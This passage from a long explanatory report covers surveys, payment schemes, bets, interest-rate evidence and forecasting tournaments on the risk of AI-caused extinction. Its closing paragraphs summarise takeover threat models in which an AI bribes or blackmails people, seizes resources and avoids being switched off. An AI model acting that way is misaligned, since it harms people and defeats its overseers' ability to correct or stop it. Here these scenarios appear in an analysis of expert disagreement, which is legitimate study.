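Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who chose option k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is this respondent's own prediction for option j. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second, with a positive weight w, rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum of zero when the respondent's predictions match the actual shares.

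This encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think. Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether the chance of extinction from AI exceeds 1%. All of them believe beforehand that either 60% or 20% of the field would honestly answer "yes", and that the two cases are equally likely. A researcher whose own answer is "yes" then considers the 60% case three times as likely as the other, and predicts that 50% will say "yes". One whose answer is "no" predicts 33%. If everyone else is honest and the sample is large, the first term has these expected values:

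| Researcher's real opinion | Expected score for answering "yes" | Expected score for answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Each type does better by telling the truth, even though neither knows which answer is correct or which is more popular.

The proof requires everyone to start from a common prior, here even odds between 60% and 20%. Suppose one researcher who would honestly say "yes" is sure that only 20% agree with her, while the others reason as before. She expects to score −0.59 if she answers honestly and 0.24 if she lies. If everyone has seen the true shares in a published survey, all their predictions are right and both answers score zero, so there is no incentive either to be honest or to lie.

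A common prior is a poor assumption for existential risk, where people may disagree largely because they started with different views of how fragile civilisation is or how often new technologies cause disasters. Anyone who designs a payment scheme on that assumption ignores part of the disagreement.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) describes a related method, peer prediction, that needs even more because the organiser must know the common prior. The organiser uses it to turn each person's answer into a forecast of what a randomly chosen peer will say, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, "yes" becomes a 50% forecast that the peer says "yes", and "no" becomes a 33% forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, a researcher who believes "yes" expects to score −0.69 for saying so and −0.75 for saying "no", if her peer is honest.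 But if everybody always says "no", they each score −0.41, which is better than honest respondents can expect, and nobody gains by being the only one to answer differently.

The truth serum has worked in surveys where lying was easy to detect. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. Participants whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than control groups did. MIT, where Prelec works, lists medical diagnosis and political forecasting among the areas in which his laboratory has applied the method.

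Honest opinions can still be wrong, so *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Many Americans wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than predicted. The method depends on the better-informed group understanding the other group's mistake. In the debate over extinction risk, both camps believe they understand the other's mistake, and no organiser can look up which camp is right.

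### Extinction contracts and prepaid bets

Prediction markets pay people who know better than the crowd, which reciprocal scoring may fail to do. But suppose a market sells a contract that pays $100 on 1 January 2100 if humanity has died out. No buyer could ever collect, so the price should stay near zero even if every trader expects extinction. (A trader might buy it hoping to sell to someone more frightened, which brings back Keynes's contest.)

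The opposite contract, which pays $100 on a set date if humanity survives until then, has the same problem. An ordinary bond that pays $100 on the same date is also worth something only if somebody is alive to spend the money. The contract and the bond should cost the same whatever traders believe about extinction, so comparing their prices can't help estimate the risk.

Play money doesn't solve this. A prediction-market page, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, lists a 7% chance that AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. It also lists a nearly identical market at 12%, but the organiser will void it in 2027, so no trader in that market can gain by being right about 2030.

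Two people can avoid the collection problem if the one who expects survival pays first. Caplan (2017), an economist who considers doom from AI fanciful, describes such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans remain on the Earth's surface. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, although he could not collect in that case.

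The risk of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even depends heavily on how he values money over time. Suppose he would accept a 2% real annual return if survival were certain. He gets $100 now and, if humanity survives the 12.95 years of the bet, repays $200, which is worth 200 / 1.02^12.95, or $155, today. If S is the probability of survival, he breaks even when 155 × S = 100, so S is about 65%. That corresponds to a 35% chance of doom over the whole period, or 3.3% a year. At a 5% return, the break-even risk is only 6% over the whole period.

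More recent bets have shorter terms and require a much higher annual risk. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 on 1 January 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes an earlier, larger bet. Colbourn's opponent, who put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports. Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any heir is alive at the end of 2027.

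| Bet | Approximate length | Break-even risk at a 2% real rate | Break-even risk at a 5% real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 years | 3.3% a year (35% in total) | 0.5% a year (6% in total) |
| Colbourn, €10,000 | 3¾ years | 15% a year (46% in total) | 13% a year (40% in total) |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 4 years | 14% a year (46% in total) | 12% a year (39% in total) |

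These percentages may not be what the pessimists believe. Yudkowsky commented under Caplan's post that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had noticed that Caplan always won his bets and thought it would be useful to have him bet on the world surviving. Colbourn's €10,000 went to a group trying to prevent the disaster, and he may value that use of the money more than spending it himself.

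The economist Scott Sumner raised a more basic objection in the same comments, asking how the bet differed from any other loan. A mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. The 2017 bet has a real interest rate of 5.5%, so if Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at 3%, the ordinary loan would have been better for him no matter how likely he thought the end of the world was. Caplan therefore described his side as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below 5.5%.

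Prepaid bets also expose the optimist to the risk of not being repaid. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on how seriously he takes the danger, since someone who expects the world to end has less reason to save for repayment. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 but struggled to find a way to guarantee that he would pay. Larger stakes would make these bets more informative about belief, but the odds would also depend more on whether the optimist trusts the other side to repay.

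People can avoid most of these problems by betting on an event less final than extinction. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) concerns whether US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. At these odds, the first side breaks even on average if the probability of such growth is 20%. They would need a somewhat higher probability if they expect the growth to make them so rich that extra money matters less to them. Both sides can expect to be alive to settle the bet, but how the result bears on extinction risk depends on what each of them thinks explosive growth implies about that risk.

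### What interest rates can show

Lenders and borrowers already trade money now for money decades ahead, in far larger amounts than any bettor could stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that the interest rates on these loans contain a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would either accelerate economic growth enormously or destroy humanity. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later, or if they expect to be dead. If either belief were widespread, it should reduce saving and push up real interest rates.

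A standard formula shows the size of the effect:

r = ρ + h + γg

The real interest rate is r = ρ + h + γg, where ρ is people's impatience, h is the annual chance of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 15% a year, it would be 16%.

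Because real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. Their follow-up paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), uses surveys from many countries and finds that long-term real rates rise when people expect faster growth, a link some economists had doubted.

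Interest rates are much less informative about extinction than about growth. Ann's 20% risk by 2100, spread evenly, adds 0.29% a year to h and would raise the rate from 3% to about 3.3%, while Ben's 0.12% would leave it almost unchanged. An investor could hardly detect that difference among everything else that moves interest rates. Even if Ann put 15 percentage points of her risk in the first ten years, the rate for that decade would rise only to about 4.6%. Low rates are evidence against a widespread belief in imminent extinction or explosive growth, but they cannot show whether investors agree with Ann or with Ben.

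Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the link between growth and interest rates, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly gives people more of what they already buy, they have little reason to save for it. But if it creates new things worth buying, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want to save more to afford them, which would push rates down.

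People may not respond to extinction risk as the formula implies either. Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. He takes this as a sign that they don't take their own view seriously, but a pessimist could reply that savings matter only if humanity survives, so it makes sense to plan for that case. Low interest rates might also reflect some chance of transformative AI and some chance of long stagnation, which would push rates in opposite directions.

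Newer evidence doesn't fit the simple prediction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this would mean that investors lowered their expectations of growth or their probability of extreme outcomes, including extinction. That would be a strange reaction to a more capable AI system. Investors may have expected something more dramatic, or the model may leave out what was moving yields.

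### What payment can and cannot add

The strongest evidence for paying forecasters is still the experiment on short-run questions, where a prize for accuracy improved forecasts whether participants were predicting outcomes or other people's answers. The improvement was modest, about half the remaining gap between the paid participants and the superforecasters, who had been accurate in earlier tournaments and spent about three times as long on the survey. Weaver and Prelec's results also suggest that payment can make people more honest, at least when they have no strong reason to coordinate on a lie.

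More effort and honesty from forecasters cannot make up for evidence that nobody has. The two COVID-19 teams of 2020 also forecast US deaths for 2021. Their rankings of the policies agreed slightly more closely than for 2020, with a correlation of 0.85. But their median forecast was about 110,000 deaths, and the country recorded almost 317,000 in the first nine months of the year. Scientists had not yet identified the Delta variant when the forecasts were made, so a larger prize would not have helped the teams foresee it.

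If Ann and Ben already work hard and say what they think, paying them more probably won't change their forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. At least one of them would have to learn something new, and the easiest source is what the other already knows.

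## What happened when experts and superforecasters were paid to persuade one another?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether people like Ann and Ben could learn from each other. Experts and superforecasters estimated the same risks, wrote down their reasons and tried to change one another's minds, with cash prizes for the most useful arguments.

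Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters, applied for funding in 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates of existential risk, and many people were citing them. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey to compare with Ord's estimates, only scattered estimates that used different definitions. The organisers spent about six months defining their own terms.

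### Recruitment, stages and payments

The organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, biological, nuclear or climate risk, and asked their own contacts to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied. Two analysts used publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third helped settle their disagreements. Karger also approached many superforecasters personally and through a forum they share. The experts and superforecasters who took part numbered 169, with 80 in one group and 89 in the other, though published summaries disagree about which group was larger. Only about ten of the experts specialised in nuclear risk.

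The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again and revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made final revisions.

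Everyone estimated the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

The organisers offered bonuses for accuracy on the short-run questions, calculated with a proper scoring rule and due in 2024 and 2030. To reward persuasion, they had teammates vote on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and paid the winners. For questions about 2100, they used a form of "shadowing": they rewarded participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say, but not for their own probabilities.

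The institute's main results use the answers that participants were not paid for. A participant could therefore earn money by arguing well about the year 2100, or by guessing what others thought about it, but had no financial reason to change her own mind.

### The final forecasts

As before, a catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people.

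| Outcome by 2100 | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% | 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

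For biological risks, the median superforecaster gave a 1.8% chance of catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens.

Experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical figures for asteroids and similar hazards, so the experts were not simply giving higher numbers for every risk. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that the two groups also gave similar forecasts on other questions with good historical data, such as global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about events without precedent, such as a global nuclear war or an AI takeover.

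The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% versus 2.1%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Alexander suggests this is because people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, whereas a hostile AI could hunt down survivors.

The superforecasters also ranked some dangers differently from earlier writers. They considered extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, whereas Ord had judged the existential risk from engineered pathogens to be thirty times the risk from nuclear war.

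The two groups had similar priorities despite the gap in their probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Karger suspects that the groups might also agree on many policies, and wonders whether researchers should look for agreement there rather than on probabilities.

### How far the forecasts moved

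In the first stage, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. In log-odds, the gap shrank by 18%.

All of this narrowing came from the experts. The superforecasters' median fell, away from the experts', though it should have risen if each side had partly persuaded the other. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the superforecasters may have persuaded the experts, or that the experts may have been reassured by news that more people were paying attention to AI safety. The change is statistically significant at the 5% level if the forecasts were independent of one another, but Karger puts little weight on that result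 because participants had spent months discussing their forecasts.

Dropout makes the movement still harder to interpret. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Suppose nine experts begin at 1, 2, 3, 3, 6, 8, 10, 15 and 20%, with a median of 6%. If the four most worried leave and nobody else changes their forecast, the median falls to 3%. Karger acknowledges that dropout was a big problem for measuring changes in belief, but he is less concerned about the final medians because he thinks the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can shift the median by leaving even if they would never have changed their forecasts.

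The abstract of Karger's *Forecasting existential risks*, a 2023 working paper, reports "minimal convergence of beliefs". According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, so inattention alone probably does not explain the result.

### Who gave high estimates

Participants who gave high estimates for one risk, such as AI, tended to give high estimates for the others, including pathogens and nuclear weapons.

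This correlation might reflect a general belief about how fragile civilisation is, a gloomy temperament, or real links between the dangers. For example, if a forecaster expects AI to help people design pathogens, a higher estimate for AI should raise her estimate for pathogens too. Karger thinks these explanations can't be told apart with the tournament's data. Some of the correlation could also come from how people use small numbers, since someone who never gives an estimate below 1% will look worried about everything.

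The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the superforecasters, the 20% who did best at this task gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. If understanding other people's views is a sign of good judgement, this counts in favour of the lower forecasts. There is some evidence that people who do well at this task are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

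The pattern could also arise without any difference in judgement. Suppose five people put the risk at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 5 and 20%, and each assumes that everyone else agrees with them. The median is 0.4%. The three with low estimates miss it by at most 0.3 percentage points, and the other two by 4.6 and 19.6. None of them understands the others better, but those with low estimates score better because most of the group is near them. To separate this effect from real insight, researchers could compare people whose own forecasts are equally far from the median.

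The experts and superforecasters also disagreed much less about the near future of AI than about 2100. The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for how AI systems would perform in 2030 on three standard tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. On other questions about AI progress the experts expected faster change, but not by a wide margin:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
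|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 | about $65 million | $35 million |
| Year by which AI will have written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |
| Year in which AI meets a long list of advanced capabilities | 2046 | 2060 |
| Chance that world economic growth exceeds 15% in some year before 2100 | 25% | 2 to 3% |

The large gap in the last row is more about AI's effect on the economy than about its capabilities. Karger's team also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found little difference in their short-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that accuracy on the questions resolved so far was not related to how high people's estimates of existential risk were.

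### Criticisms of the sample

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Concern about AI is common in the movement, so the experts may have been more worried than their fields as a whole. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested that experts who agree to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers may also be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, whereas long tournaments are a familiar hobby for superforecasters. The reader proposed giving everyone a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison.

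Selection may also have made the gap look smaller than it is. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters declined his invitation because they thought the experts were simply wrong and expected not to enjoy the exercise. If many others stayed away for the same reason, the median among participating superforecasters is higher than it would be among all superforecasters, and the true gap is larger.

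Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, says he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. However, he saw only a small part of the tournament. Scott Alexander, who quotes McCluskey's account on Astral Codex Ten, adds that many participants had probably never heard the arguments about AI extinction before, perhaps including experts on something like robot arms.

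Karger accepts that the selection of experts was "somewhat ad hoc". He would prefer to start with a defined population, as Katja Grace does when she surveys people who have published AI research. Her survey's median was 5%, for a broader outcome than extinction, which is close to the tournament experts' initial 6% and final 3%. A sample with more machine-learning researchers would therefore not necessarily have given a very different median.

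Another criticism is that the organisers anchored participants by giving them a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The list may have kept the experts' answers near 5%, but the superforecasters had the same list and their final estimates were more than ten times lower.

The tournament also ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which changed public discussion of AI. Alexander estimated how much this might matter using the forecasting website Metaculus, where users raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023. A proportional increase would have moved the superforecasters from about 2% to 5%, still less than half of the experts' 12%. The institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, and most did not want to change their forecasts.

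Reviewers also criticised the analysis. The Unjournal commissioned two public reviews of the working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). It later used the AI model Claude to compare the working paper with the journal version. By Claude's assessment, the published article had not adopted several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical measures and tests. The Unjournal said that Claude or the reviewers might be mistaken.

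### Criticisms of the discussion

Participants complained more about the format than about one another. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates, by which time he had forgotten most of his reasoning. His team had a dozen members, most identified only by anonymous usernames, and he thought teams of three to five would have worked better. Another participant said that many conversations had changed his mind, but perhaps never one in a comment thread, and that he kept wanting to set up calls during the tournament.

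McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. They asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59. He would rather have spent the time on a few central issues, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He thought more time alone would not have helped, since the discussion had largely run its course after a couple of weeks.

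Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened. Some impressed him, while others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one common exchange, an expert would cite Ord's estimate and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. But he also saw people revise their forecasts after others pointed out facts they had missed.

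He argues that critics can always say participants should have spent longer on a question, and that this tournament got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks. Still, he would ask fewer questions next time and give the debate more structure. In a 2023 follow-up, his team had opponents discuss only AI, and more closely, but they again converged very little, so the tournament's format probably doesn't fully explain why its participants kept disagreeing.

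### Why so few people changed their minds

In their journal article, Karger and colleagues describe the lack of movement as puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities by exactly as much as new evidence warrants. A Bayesian multiplies her starting odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, so to move from the superforecasters' 0.5% to the experts' 6%, she would need evidence about 13 times more probable if AI will cause extinction than if it won't. Other people's considered opinions are evidence too. If both groups had given the two initial medians equal weight in log-odds, they would have met at about 1.8%. Instead, the experts' median moved 29% of the way to the superforecasters' starting point, and the superforecasters' median moved slightly away from the experts'.

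Karger and colleagues find this less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. A forecaster who is wrong about 2024 will soon be embarrassed, so she has much more incentive to check her reasoning than someone forecasting the state of the world in 2100. To support this explanation, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These believers also overestimated how high other participants' long-run forecasts would be, as might happen if they mostly noticed views like their own.

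Both findings have other plausible explanations. Suppose some measure of AI's power stands at 1 in 2022. One forecaster expects it to grow by 30% a year, and another by 0.3 a year. Their forecasts for 2024 are 1.69 and 1.60, which are hard to tell apart, but their forecasts for 2050 are about 1,550 and 9.4. Two people can therefore agree about the near future and differ enormously about the distant future without either becoming careless. Karger similarly says in his interview that the start of an exponential curve is hard to distinguish from a flat line.

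Worried forecasters might overestimate other people's forecasts because they spend time with people who share their worry. Someone whose colleagues mostly put the risk at 10% will probably guess too high for a group of strangers, even if they aren't seeking confirmation. The confirmation theory should also apply to sceptics, since a person who gives AI extinction a probability of 0.01% is just as safe from embarrassment before 2100. Extreme scepticism is harder to spot on a percentage scale.

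Participants may also have heard little that was new, and a Bayesian should not change her view on hearing an argument she has already taken into account. McCluskey reports that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as the latest in a long series of overhyped advances, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a man who doubted that AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the man had similar doubts they never got to discuss.

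People can also discount an opinion because they find the reasons behind it unconvincing. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before he read the results and lowered it to 20–25% afterwards. He says he would have felt more pressure to defer if McCluskey's account had not made the sceptics' arguments sound so weak.

Part of the gap comes from different expectations about AI progress. After the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. The experts would presumably not have gone below their 3% on the same supposition, so the groups would still have differed by a factor of at least three. Disagreement about timing can therefore explain at most about half of the gap, measured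 in log-odds. The rest must have other sources, such as beliefs about how dangerous advanced AI will be or how fragile civilisation is. Arguments about AI timelines would do little to change those beliefs.

Team loyalty may also have contributed. Experts and superforecasters discussed the questions within their own groups before meeting each other, and one participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Future organisers could test this by putting some participants in mixed teams from the start.

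The confirmation theory holds that the prospect of feedback keeps people open to correction. If so, they should have changed their minds more about 2024 than about 2100, and checking this would help distinguish the theory from these rivals. Karger says forecasts on the short-run questions also converged very little, which counts against the theory. But he also says too few people answered those questions at both the start and the end for his team to measure the change properly.

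## Did closer and longer argument bring opponents together?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up study that addressed many of the complaints about the tournament. It had 22 participants instead of 169, covered only AI, and had opponents talk regularly by video call. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) as an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents restate each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The two groups finished with medians of 20% and 0.12%, the same as Ann's and Ben's forecasts.

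### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers looked for them first by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then by searching more widely.

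Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls. They also steered discussion on an online forum and stepped in a few times when it turned combative. The institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

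The sceptics spent some of their extra time studying the other side's case. The organisers asked them to read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent programme of sceptical arguments for the concerned group. If the superforecasters of 2022 were unworried only because they had barely encountered the arguments, as Scott Alexander suspected, this project should have made them more worried.

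Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse." The collapse had to begin before 2100 and keep either the world economy below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the population below 1 million for at least a million consecutive years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. The definition excludes a future in which AI takes control but a large human population survives.

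### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds, compared with 18% in the tournament. There is little sign that the sceptics were persuaded. Their median rose slightly, but their mean fell. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another changed theirs only to correct a typing error.

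Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six gave policy responses to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were reacting more seriously than some participants had expected. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination to slow AI research now looked more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and the project may have prompted that thinking.

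Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another now thought that an AI takeover, if it happened, was less likely to be an existential catastrophe, and the last gave no reason. The study had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news that spring without joining the debates, so it cannot show how much of the five-point fall came from the arguments.

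### Did the two sides understand each other?

In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. For the sceptical side, the sceptics and the concerned group both named the arguments that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics also knew that the concerned group worried about rapid progress, commercial pressure to be careless, and the unsolved problem of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

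The lists did not match completely. The sceptics left out the concerned group's claim that survival requires many things to go right. The concerned group's summary had no theme matching the sceptics' view that 2100 is too soon, although two of its members praised the related point that businesses may be slow to adopt AI. Both omissions matter because the two groups turned out to differ greatly over timing and over whether doom or survival is the default.

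Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some people on each side still thought the other side misunderstood their arguments or had the facts wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, since people can list an argument without grasping why anyone finds it convincing, and the researchers themselves judged how similar the lists were. For a stricter test, each side could write out the other's case in full, and supporters of that case could try to distinguish it from versions written by their own side. Still, most participants clearly knew the basic arguments they were rejecting, so ignorance of them cannot explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

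### Different timetables and different disasters

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap. Even one of the best questions participants found that would be answered by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair of opponents. The groups also agreed that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%.

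The two groups differed greatly on what would follow. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never", which suggests that they thought displacement was less than 50% likely ever to happen. Some participants did not consider displacement a bad outcome.

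The sceptics therefore expected about 350 years to pass between very capable AI and AI that runs the world. To find out why, the researchers studied the sceptics' written reasons and interviewed three of them. Some compared AI to self-driving cars, which can handle most of a journey long before they can do without a human driver. Others expected robots to lag far behind software, or thought AI would run short of useful training data. The median sceptic also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, perhaps because of cost or a collective decision. The concerned group's median was 4%.

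Concerned participants replied that an AI would not need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people, or act through computer systems. They also expected AI to speed up AI research, so that the step from human-level to far superhuman systems would be short.

Another survey, suggested by a participant, covered a wider set of harms over a thousand years: AI-caused extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

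| Period | Median concerned participant | Median sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of these harms before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The columns do not add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. Subtracting the last row from 100% gives a 40% chance of serious harm according to the concerned group and 30% according to the sceptics, which is the study's most surprising result. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods and about a broader range of harms.

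Most of the narrowing in the gap between the groups seems to come from counting a wider range of harms. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms by the same date, it was less than five times as high, and extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio to 1.3. The groups were also partly worried about different things. Before 2100, the sceptics gave no more than 0.03% to each of three routes to extinction (misuse, an AI's deliberate choice, and accident), so nearly all of their 7.6% for the wider set must come from lesser harms. The concerned group gave 12% to extinction by an AI's deliberate choice alone. The groups could therefore agree that AI may go badly wrong within a thousand years and still disagree widely about whether, and how, it would cause an existential catastrophe.

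Most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe, about two-thirds on a logarithmic scale, was already present in their forecasts of mass death. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. Comparing these figures with the final forecasts of existential catastrophe suggests, very roughly, that the sceptics expected about one in eight such disasters to become existential, and the concerned group about five in eight. The sceptics' point that some people would survive in remote places therefore explains only part of the gap.

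Much of that larger part concerns what goals an advanced AI would have. Sceptics argued that few of the goals an AI might have would require wiping out humanity. One sceptic estimated a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and thought some other sceptics would find that high. Sceptics also argued that violence and deception have drawbacks for the AI, and that systems trained on human data would probably pick up human values.

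The concerned participants thought counting goals was a mistake, because very different goals give an AI the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. An AI whose only goal was to add money to a bank account might still treat people as competitors for energy or as a threat to its plans. Sceptics accepted that this was possible but wanted to see it happen in real systems before treating it as likely.

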